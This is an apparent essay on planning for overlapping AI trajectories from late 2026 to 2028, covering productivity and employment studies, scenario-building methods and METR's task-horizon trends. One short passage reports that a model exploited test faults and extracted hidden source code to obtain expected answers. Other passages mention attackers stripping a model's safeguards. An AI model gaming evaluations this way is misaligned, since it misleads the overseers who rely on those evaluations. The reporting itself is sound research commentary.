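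The company was on more than one trajectory even within its own code. AI use raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is reassuring, but that measure would not reveal a slow build-up of code that nobody understands.

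By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and monthly spending on one of its tools had risen from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Because of this successful adoption, the company would have much more to lose than in 2024 under the other two trajectories, if a correction forced AI suppliers to raise their prices or an incident led to restrictions on coding agents.

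Developers can write more code without producing more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the study's estimates of output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

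| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that people and AI are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what this implies, take a single stage and give code and human effort equal weight (an invented simplification):

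output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs and output start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and release it. Better AI could remove this limit by taking over the later stages too. The company in He and colleagues' study has started to hand review over to AI.

Customers are another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose on three of four large app marketplaces and changed little on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need time to find them. An investor would expect a boom in software revenue from counting commits but not from counting users.

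Young workers face another trajectory. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It covers all AI-exposed occupations and remains when computer jobs and technology firms are excluded. Older workers have no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them, with no sign of extra departures.

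Remote work is a rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so they hire experienced people instead. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When both are included, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically insignificant. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote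 work, but found no consistent harm to pay in those exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for remote work reduces this gap to 15 points. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, reducing the gap to 9 points. However, this adjustment might remove part of AI's real effect if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

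The two teams measure different things over different periods, so both may be partly right, and neither claims to have settled the matter. Lambert and Schindler study who gets hired up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count who has a job in mid-2026. Junior hiring started to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started the decline, but it may have prolonged it. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which we wouldn't expect if remote work were the only cause.

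### A family with a mortgage

Suppose a couple in Bristol have a 17-year-old daughter. The mother, 47, processes insurance claims, and the father is a nurse in a public hospital. They last refinanced their mortgage before interest rates rose in 2022, and their low-rate deal ends in 2027. The mother has a pension fund of £160,000, half of it in AI shares. She may not have chosen those shares. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) notes that AI companies make up a growing part of American share indices, which many pension funds follow. The daughter is choosing between accountancy and physiotherapy.

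| | AI replaces office staff | AI shares and investment fall | Serious incidents lead to restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's job | Large loss if the insurer cuts staff | Loss if a recession follows | Possible gain, if rules slow automation |
| Father's job | Little effect | Little effect at first; smaller pay rises if public budgets shrink | Disruption if attackers hit the hospital |
| Daughter's course | Fewer first jobs in accountancy | Fewer first jobs in most fields | Depends on which uses of AI are restricted |
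| Mortgage | Higher payments if an investment boom keeps interest rates up | Lower payments if rates fall; stricter lenders | Little effect |
| Mother's pension | Gain if AI companies earn the profits | Large loss | Probable loss |

The job and the pension matter most financially. Suppose that if the mother loses her job, she takes a year to find another and misses £2,000 a month in take-home pay, or £24,000 in total. Suppose also that AI shares either rise by 30%, adding £24,000 to her pension, or fall by 40%, taking £32,000 from it. These are the family's gains and losses, ignoring redundancy pay, benefits and tax.

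| | She keeps her job | She loses her job |
|---|---|---|
| **AI shares rise** | +£24,000 | £0 |
| **AI shares fall** | −£32,000 | −£56,000 |

If displacement comes with a boom, the pension's gains make up for the lost wages, at least on paper, but if it comes with a market fall, the family loses on both. The loss would probably be larger than the table shows, because finding work takes longer in a recession. An 18-month search would bring the loss to £68,000.

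Displacement could come with either a boom or a market fall. In a boom, AI companies may make large profits because insurers pay for software instead of clerks. AI systems would still work after a fall in share prices, and the Open Frontier scenario has both a market fall and considerable displacement. A recession could also turn a slow loss of jobs into a sudden one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have so far adjusted mostly by hiring fewer beginners, which suggests that the mother's job is safer than her daughter's first one. But an insurer under financial pressure might start dismissing experienced clerks too, and then find that it could manage without replacing them.

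Even in the boom, the family could run out of cash. People in Britain can't normally draw on a private pension before they are 55 (57 from April 2028), so the mother's gain won't pay the mortgage. Suppose the family can get by on £3,500 a month, the father takes home £2,500 and they have £12,000 in savings. Without the mother's pay, their savings last 12 months. According to Milliken and Seers, just over a million households in the family's position face a median rise of £200 a month in mortgage payments over the next year. With that rise, the savings would last only 10 months and run out before the mother found work. The family would need £21,600 to get through an 18-month search.

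The mortgage also weakens the offset between job and pension. The Bank of England thinks that AI investment may be adding to upward pressure on interest rates worldwide, because companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for money. A boom that lifts the pension could also make the mortgage more expensive. A market fall might bring rates down, but perhaps not soon, since energy prices are a major cause of the current rise.

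The daughter will decide within the two-year window, but she won't look for a job until about 2030. Today's hiring figures will be old by then, and in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that they do not know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. They find that young people have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge that can be learned from textbooks, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on practice. This suggests that routine accountancy is more exposed than physiotherapy.

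Her exposure also depends on why entry-level hiring is falling. If AI is the cause, the subject she studies matters a great deal. If remote work is the cause, she could do well as an accountant at a firm that trains its beginners in the office. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic on this point, because better management could fix the problem.

Her choice affects the whole family's risks. If she became an accountant, software could damage both her career and her mother's. If she joined her father in the health service as a physiotherapist, both their careers would depend on public spending.

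### Is this all one trajectory?

A sceptic could say that these cases are different sides of a single trajectory, the progress of AI. Better models attract investment, businesses adopt them, some workers lose out, attackers misuse the same models and governments respond. On this view, a planner should watch capability and expect the rest to follow.

Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate, routine, machine-readable tasks. If so, remote work and AI, the two explanations for the loss of entry-level jobs, are successive stages of one process.

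One way to test the objection is to ask how much a planner could work out about one part of AI's course from the others. Any part, such as adoption or share prices, can be written as:

change in one part = (its sensitivity × change in a common cause) + its own separate change

The objection is right if the separate changes are small, but in the 2026 evidence they are large. AI capability grew during the autumn while share prices fell. The share of British businesses using AI doubled, yet few consider it important to their work. Developers on GitHub wrote far more code, but use of new apps did not rise. Someone who knew only how fast capability was growing would probably have predicted at least one of these outcomes wrongly.

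Exposures also differ, even where they look alike. Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and to remote work. The square of this is 0.59, so an occupation's rank on one measure accounts for about 59% of the variation in its rank on the other. Because of the remaining 41%, researchers can compare the two explanations, and a school-leaver can choose work that is more exposed to AI than to remote work, or the reverse.

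The Government Office for Science changed its method for a similar reason. Its 2023 scenarios treated job losses as part of AI adoption. After comments from reviewers, it made labour displacement a separate uncertainty to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

The objection is stronger for longer periods and more extreme outcomes. Over twenty years, most firms may adopt whatever works, and share prices may come to reflect what AI companies earn. In the Take-Off scenario, very high capability, widespread job losses and poor security all arrive by 2030. A common cause also makes it risky to treat trajectories as independent. For the family in Bristol, the pension insures against redundancy only while AI profits and job losses rise together, and a market fall could end that protection.

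## How is a set of overlapping scenarios built?

The Bristol family would lose most if two trajectories coincided and the mother lost her job while AI shares were down. Whether a set of scenarios includes that combination depends largely on how its authors built it. The main methods differ in how many factors they allow to vary and whether they combine them into finished stories.

### One graded variable

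The simplest method is to take one factor, usually AI capability, divide its possible course into levels, and work out what would follow at each level. The appliedAI Institute built its three scenarios this way. In February 2026, the OECD published four paths for AI capability to 2030.

The Government Office for Science also lets readers use its three capability trajectories without the five stories. In the slowest, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks that would take an experienced human days, in fields such as software engineering. In the middle one, they complete tasks that would take a month or longer, and in the fastest they can pursue goals over any length of time. A hospital choosing scheduling software could use these trajectories to ask how soon each product would look outdated.

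Scenarios graded by AI capability are easy to compare, but they hide overlap because everything else becomes a consequence of capability. Such a set can include an investment crash that follows slow progress, but not one during fast progress. A ministry that cares mainly about what AI can do may accept this, but a saver with AI shares in her pension needs at least one more variable.

### Two axes

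In a typical scenario workshop, a small group of experts lists the factors that could shape the future and picks the two it considers most uncertain. It gives each factor two contrasting values, combines these into four themes, and writes a story for each. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object in *Polyscene* that a workshop considers only the factors it has time for and can carry the biases of the experts who run it.

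*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), introduces its scenarios with two axes. The first is whether automated research drives rapid gains in capability or progress levels off into narrower tools. The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI development or several compete. These axes give four quadrants, but CFG wrote five core scenarios, each with two endings, because it used the axes to present the set and built it from more factors.

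Planners can choose two axes so that the scenarios include one particular overlap. If one axis is fast or slow progress and the other is rising or falling investment, one quadrant combines fast progress with a crash, and planners have to write a scenario for it. They must then place every other factor in one quadrant or another. If they put serious AI incidents only in the quadrant with fast progress and rising investment, because incidents seem to belong there, readers won't see how incidents would play out in a slump.

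### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis starts with more factors. It gives each one a few possible values, lists every combination and removes those that make no sense. For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the first British set, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined this method with workshops in 2023 and consulted more than 70 experts.

The team began with five critical uncertainties, or unknowns that matter greatly to the outcome. These were capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Each had two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as full stories.

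Testing outcomes in pairs saves work when there are many factors. The 2026 update, for example, has 15,625 possible profiles but only 375 pairs of levels to check. However, ruling out a single pair eliminates many combinations. In the 2023 exercise, deciding that highly capable AI could not coexist with low use would remove 8 of the 32 combinations.

Voting for diversity also discourages overlap. Experts who want five clearly different scenarios have a reason to reject one that resembles two others, even though a planner may face such a mixture.

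The Government Office for Science worked quickly because the government wanted the scenarios for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the office warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives. It also left out any largely benign future because it wanted to test policy against difficult problems. In the June 2026 update, it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

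CFG used the same method with more factors and simpler values. It listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, and most have a checkable definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole R&D process for AI at least threefold. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" has to bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China.

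Nine yes-or-no factors have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG looked for pairs and triplets to discard, and each discarded pair would remove 128 of the 512. One discarded pair combined an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments with no automated AI research. CFG reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research could bring. This is debatable, because the British Open Frontier scenario has high international tension, export controls and rival American and Chinese blocs without full automation of AI research.

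CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered these less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. The published set is therefore not a full list of the futures CFG thought possible.

The search for independent factors had another drawback, because it left out two of the Bristol family's main worries, job losses and a global economic crisis. CFG dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become, and an economic crisis because it would matter mainly through its effect on funding for AI. This kept the analysis manageable, but neither factor could then vary separately. A planner concerned with jobs or pensions would have to choose different factors.

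CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, then revised them after showing drafts to 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry. For example, the arms race between governments led to acute conflict in the draft. Some reviewers suggested that countries might instead avoid direct conflict and settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings.

### How a finished story hides overlap

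In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI runs short of good training data, investors lose interest and progress slows during 2026. One ending, "Decentralised mayhem", then goes as follows:

- In mid-2027, a leading company's last big training run succeeds, and its agents become much more reliable.
- Four months later, a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download.
- In December 2027, a research collective removes the model's safeguards, and hackers use it to attack shops, transport firms and local governments.
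- By mid-2028, the United States, the EU and China have banned the open publication of large models.

A story labeled "plateau" contains an investment slump, a jump in capability, serious incidents and government restrictions, all within about two years. A hospital manager who read only the label would probably prepare for slow progress.

Even a careful reader can't easily tell which parts of the story depend on each other. The hackers needed a capable model without safeguards, but it's unclear whether they also needed the slump. The other ending, "A bright winter", helps a little. It has the same slump, but the big training run disappoints, AI shares crash and essential services have strong defences against cybercrime. The slump can therefore come with or without a wave of attacks, but readers have to compare the two stories in detail to learn this.

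Dates make the problem worse. CFG finished its scenarios in April 2025, and AI progress has not levelled off in 2026 as Plateau describes. A reader might discard the whole story for that reason, even though the sequence in which stripped safeguards lead to cyber attacks and then to hurried laws doesn't depend on a plateau in 2026. If CFG had described that sequence separately, a wrong date elsewhere in the story would not have affected it.

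### Limitations of the British set

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that none of its scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. It generally assumes that capability drives adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It accepts that this assumption could fail, in which case AI might displace fewer workers than its capability suggests.

The scenarios also focus on technology and politics, so effects such as loneliness, inequality and job quality appear only in the sections on adoption and jobs. Shortages of computing power, data and energy could limit AI in more futures than the scenarios suggest. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention, which the scenarios do not cover.

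New government restrictions are an outside event for a hospital manager, just as a flood would be. Anyone outside government who uses the British set of scenarios should therefore add a trajectory for British policy.

An organisation that borrows a set of scenarios can also narrow it. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning by assuming AI would be highly capable and asking how the health system would use it. It kept three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This kept the exercise focused on difficult questions, such as whether Britain should build or buy its AI systems. But the two omitted scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are the ones in which the AI market falls. A hospital relying only on the department's selection might not plan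 for its software supplier going bankrupt.

### Themes instead of combinations

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, takes a looser approach. It draws four scenarios from 20 earlier insights about AI and organises each around a theme:

- In "AI everywhere all at once", AI systems constantly watch people and make decisions about them.
- In "Wired for connection", people rely on AI agents for company, advice and introductions.
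- In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions use unreliable AI, and its victims struggle to get mistakes corrected.
- In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI changes most workplaces, with uneven benefits and some embarrassing reversals.

These themes can easily overlap, and one person could encounter all four in a day. Two of the Canadian comic strips show events that could happen in the same household. In one, a father's AI assistant hands over his biometric data for a pizza coupon. In the other, a man stays up until midnight correcting an AI system's mistakes.

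The format makes it easy to imagine effects together but gives little help in working out when they would occur. All four scenarios assume that AI is already in wide use, so the set can't test a plan against low adoption. The set also doesn't describe how one theme affects the chance of another. For example, a scandal over an unreliable system might make people less willing to let AI agents run their social lives, but the reader has to supply that link.

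### Searching for diverse scenarios by computer

Polyscene, the software that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, searches for a diverse set of scenarios. An analyst describes the starting situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also picks the drivers, the facts that distinguish one outcome from another. The software then looks for every combination of driver values reachable within a set number of events and returns one story for each.

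In each story, actors must have a reason for what they do, and events must be connected. Something the organisation cares about must change, and the ending must differ from what the organisation already expects. The software doesn't rank stories by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures.

In an AI version, the drivers could be whether investment has fallen and whether governments have restricted AI agents. The analyst might specify that governments restrict agents only after a serious incident. The software would then have to include such an incident in every story that ended in restrictions, so readers could see how each outcome came about.

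Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on wars and shipping disruptions, not AI. In one case, they described relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes, and the software found eight of them. Five pairs fought in at least one of the eight, including the three that did go to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

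That result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote the rules after these wars had started. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. The software also did worse on overlap. All three wars overlapped with one another, but the set included only one of the three overlapping pairs, the two wars involving Iran. No story combined the war in Ukraine with either of the others.

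The limit on events helps explain this. A war in the model needs at least a mobilisation and a strike, and also a threat if the two countries are not yet hostile. With a limit of four events, the software found no outcome with two wars. Raising the limit from five to seven added three outcomes, each with two wars. Overlaps take longer to describe than single events, so a limit on story length tends to remove them first. The same probably happens in workshops that ask for a one-page story.

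### Cross-impact balances

Morphological analysis tests whether two outcomes can coexist. With Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance analysis, analysts estimate how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each of the others. They then add up these influences for every combination of outcomes and keep the combinations that are consistent with their own influences.

The usual scale runs from −3, for a strong push against an outcome, to +3, for a strong push towards it. To check a combination, the analyst takes each factor in turn and totals the scores that each of its possible states receives from the other factors. The combination passes if every factor's state in it scores at least as high as that factor's other possible states. Several weak influences can therefore outweigh one strong one, which a list of forbidden pairs can't show.

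Influence can also differ by direction. Fast capability gains may strongly encourage employers to cut staff, while staff cuts do little to speed up AI research. The method is well suited to overlapping trajectories because it keeps the building blocks separate and leaves the links between them open to challenge. Its weakness, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, is that it produces an end state rather than a sequence of events.

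### An illustrative set for late 2026 to late 2028

The following example set has four trajectories, each on a "card", shown here as one column of the table. The thresholds and scores are invented, and a real planning group would debate all of them.

| | Fast gains | Correction | Restrictions | Job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | AI agents reliably complete office tasks that take a skilled person a week | Spending on AI data centres falls by at least a third within a year | After a serious incident, the UK, the US or the EU suspends widely used AI agents | Large employers dismiss existing office staff because agents do their work |
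| **Mechanism** | AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems | Revenues disappoint or customers switch to cheaper models, and lenders withdraw | Attackers strip a model's safeguards, or developers lose control of agents, and voters demand action | One employer cuts costs this way and its competitors follow |
| **Who is exposed** | Buyers with long software contracts; colleges that revise courses slowly | Pension savers; lenders; customers of small AI suppliers | Organisations that can't work without agents | Clerks; towns with one large office employer |
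| **Signs** | Longer task horizons; less human checking outside software | Cancelled data centres; failed funding rounds | More serious incidents; emergency bills in parliaments | Redundancy notices that cite AI; more departures, not just less hiring |
| **Plans it would break** | A five-year contract for today's tools | Dependence on one supplier or on current prices | A service with no manual backup | Retraining clerks for other clerical work |

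The condition has to be narrow enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. "Job cuts" therefore means dismissing existing staff and excludes hiring fewer beginners, which is mainly what the evidence shows so far. The last row matters most to planners, because they can leave out any trajectory that would break none of their plans.

The next table shows how each trajectory (row) affects the others (columns). The starting scores represent all influences from outside these trajectories. Fast capability gains start at +1 because capability has recently risen fast. Restrictions and job cuts start at −1 because they are not expected to happen unless other trajectories promote them.

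| Effect on: | Fast gains | Correction | Restrictions | Job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting score** | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Fast gains** | | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| **Correction** | −1 | | +1 | +1 |
| **Restrictions** | −1 | +1 | | −1 |
| **Job cuts** | 0 | −1 | +1 | |

Some scores follow published reasoning. Fast gains get +2 for their effect on job cuts because CFG thinks job losses depend largely on AI's autonomy. Job cuts could provoke a public backlash, which CFG thinks would make a halt to AI scaling more likely. A correction gets only −1 for its effect on fast gains because developers could still use data centres that investors had already paid for, as they do in Plateau.

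Other scores are closer to guesses. Restrictions get +1 for their effect on a correction because they might frighten investors. But in "Decentralised mayhem", AI companies make money by selling protection against the attacks, so the score could be zero or negative.

This is a simplified version of the method, in which a trajectory influences the others only if it happens. A positive total means that a trajectory should happen, a negative total means that it shouldn't, and zero fits either way. Take the combination of fast gains, restrictions and job cuts, without a correction:

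Fast gains: +1 − 1 + 0 = 0

Correction: 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 = −1

Restrictions: −1 + 1 + 1 = +1

Job cuts: −1 + 2 − 1 = 0

All four totals fit, so the combination passes. Fast gains alone do not pass, because job cuts would then total −1 + 2 = +1 and should happen too.

Four trajectories have 16 combinations, and four of these pass:

- fast gains and restrictions
- fast gains, restrictions and job cuts
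- a correction alone
- a correction and restrictions

Three of the four contain an overlap, and three contain restrictions, even though restrictions started with a negative score.

Changing one score can alter the result. If one member of the planning group thinks restrictions would slow AI progress more and changes that score from −1 to −2, both combinations with fast gains fail, and only the two with a correction remain. Fast gains lead to restrictions, and restrictions now stop fast gains, so the two can't form a stable combination. But they could still happen one after the other within two years, and a plan would have to cope with both. Planners should therefore use the test to find interesting combinations and disagreements, not to decide what is possible.

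A correction combined with job cuts also fails. Employers who replace clerks with software give AI companies more revenue, which makes a correction less likely, and public anger about the job cuts would probably lead to restrictions. But this combination should stay in the set, because the scores are uncertain and it is the one that would cost the Bristol family £56,000 or more.

A combination deserves its own plan if preparations that work for each trajectory separately would fail when they coincide. By that standard, three are worth planning for:

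- **Fast gains and job cuts, then restrictions.** An insurer replaces its claims clerks with agents, and a government suspends the agents a year later. A manual backup that exists only on paper is useless once the clerks have gone. If the restrictions came first, the insurer would still have its staff.
- **A correction and restrictions.** A hospital's AI supplier goes bankrupt. The hospital had planned to switch to another supplier, but regulators have suspended that supplier's agents as well.
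- **A correction and job cuts.** A town council has arranged to retrain dismissed clerks, but few local employers are hiring in the slump, and the council's own income has fallen.

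## Why two years, and what takes the place of dates?

A town council that may have to retrain dismissed clerks needs to know how far ahead to plan and when to start spending. Nobody can reliably predict the date of the job cuts, so the council can't plan around one. It can instead choose a planning period short enough that the possible futures don't differ too much, and tie its spending to things it can observe.

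### How fast the possibilities spread

The task horizon gives a rough idea of how quickly uncertainty grows. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later accounts of METR's work, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days. If any of these trends continues:

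growth = 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 | 48 | 170 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 | 510 | 4,100 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 300 | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Fastest ÷ slowest | 5 | 22 | 100 | 500 |

If we apply these factors to METR's estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, then by February 2028 AI models could complete tasks that take a person one working month (160 hours) on the slowest trend, about five months on the middle one and nearly two years on the fastest. A council can picture all three and consider how each would affect office jobs. By February 2030, the range runs from about one year of work to more than 500 years. The upper figure hardly means anything, especially as METR counts only tasks that people could not easily divide among themselves.

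Two years is a compromise, and nothing special happens at that point. The trends diverge less over one year, but many plans made now would not take effect in that time. Over four years, a plan that suits the slowest trend probably has little in common with one that suits the fastest.

### Limits of the data

The three trends come from the same measurements and differ mainly in which years they include. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because older models scored lower on the new set and newer ones scored higher. This revision nearly tripled the growth projected over two years, from about 100-fold to about 300-fold.

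Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval around the 12-hour figure runs from 5 hours to 66. The three trends predict growth of 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 times over six months. These predictions are much closer together than the two ends of the interval, so the council can't tell from a single new reading which trend AI is following.

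Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how such cases were treated.

A more basic objection is that the tasks don't resemble most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them contrived and argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and biased. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work. The human completion times it uses are closer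 to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the gap between how models perform on benchmarks and at work. Using figures from inside two AI companies, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and is higher than the company's own.

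If the gap stayed at 33 times, progress on real work would follow the same trend about five doublings later. At four months per doubling, that is a 20-month delay, which would matter a great deal in a two-year plan. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case progress on real work follows a slower trend. But agents are still improving at real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, their estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

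METR's November update also suggests that progress differs between kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A council should therefore not assume that a rising horizon for software applies to a job that is mostly judgement.

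METR's past projection has held up fairly well for the tasks METR does measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) calculated that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. Twenty months later, Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is slightly early, though it is unclear whether the range of tasks is as wide as METR had in mind.

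### Budgets, laws and power connections

A planning window should also suit the decisions in it. A council that sets its budget every year will set two budgets between late 2026 and late 2028. It could also buy one large computer system in that time, because the appliedAI Institute says public procurement of major IT projects takes 12 to 24 months. A one-year retraining course fits too, if the council arranges it soon. A student could choose a three-year degree within the window but not finish it.

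Legislation can take longer than two years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its duties applying in stages after that. A government starting from nothing in late 2026 might not have a comparable law working by late 2028, so a two-year plan should rely mainly on existing powers and bills already under way.

Data centres take even longer, usually two to four years from the decision to build until they open, according to the appliedAI Institute. In many regions the electricity grid delays them.

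A scenario can still include events whose dates are known. The United States will elect a president in November 2028, and the age at which most people in Britain can start drawing a private pension rises in April 2028. If an AI accident happened a month before the American election, candidates might promise restrictions that nobody would have proposed a year earlier. A planner can examine that case without predicting whether or when the accident will happen.

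The appliedAI Institute uses a longer window of 36 months, arguing that beyond this the interactions between capability, investment and institutions become too complex for planning to be useful. It recommends revisiting the assumptions every year. In the table above, the spread between trends reaches about 100 times at three years, but a three-year window also covers most data centres that a government might approve today. The choice between two and three years depends mostly on what the planner has to decide.

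Many other studies, including those by the Government Office for Science and the OECD, look ahead to 2030. A round year is easy to remember, but the period it covers shrinks as time passes. The first British scenarios, prepared in 2023, looked seven years ahead. Someone who reads a 2030 scenario in late 2028 will be looking less than two years ahead, using a story written for a much longer period.

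### Moving the window forward

An energy planner could object that a two-year window is useless for infrastructure. If a grid connection takes four years, all its benefits fall outside the window, so a plan that ends in 2028 would never include it.

The plan covers only decisions made within the two-year window and traces the course of AI only that far, but the results of those decisions can come later. A four-year grid project, for example, involves decisions such as applying for a connection, buying land, ordering transformers and starting construction. Only the first two might fall before late 2028. The planner can ask whether each of those two is worth making under the trajectories in the set, and leave the expensive later steps until more is known.

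The planner then moves the window forward, perhaps every six months. In spring 2027 it would run to spring 2029, and in autumn 2027 to autumn 2029. At each revision, the planner checks what has happened, rewrites the trajectories if necessary and considers the decisions that now fall within the window for the first time.

Annual revision may be too slow. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and by October its leaders had published an interim update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had gone from a recent development to everyday tools in the meantime. But a council that rewrote its plan every month would mostly be reacting to noise, because each reading is so uncertain.

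With a moving two-year window, a planner may postpone a project that pays off in five years forever, because it can look like a poor use of money in every plan. To prevent this, the planner can keep a separate list of slow projects and note the last point at which each could start and still be ready in time. Moving the window also doesn't help with long-lived choices that are hard to reverse, such as building a power station that will run for 40 years. Those choices need a longer study, in which the course of AI is only one of many unknowns.

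### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027* shows why dates are attractive and why they cause trouble. The story describes the future period by period, under headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

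Dates are useful because claims about the future are often so vague that nobody can tell afterwards whether they were right. People can check a dated story against what happens. An undated scenario is harder to check.

In November 2025, the team added a note to prevent misunderstandings. They explained that they did not know exactly when AI would reach human-level general ability, that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot, as these invented probabilities show.

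| When it happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
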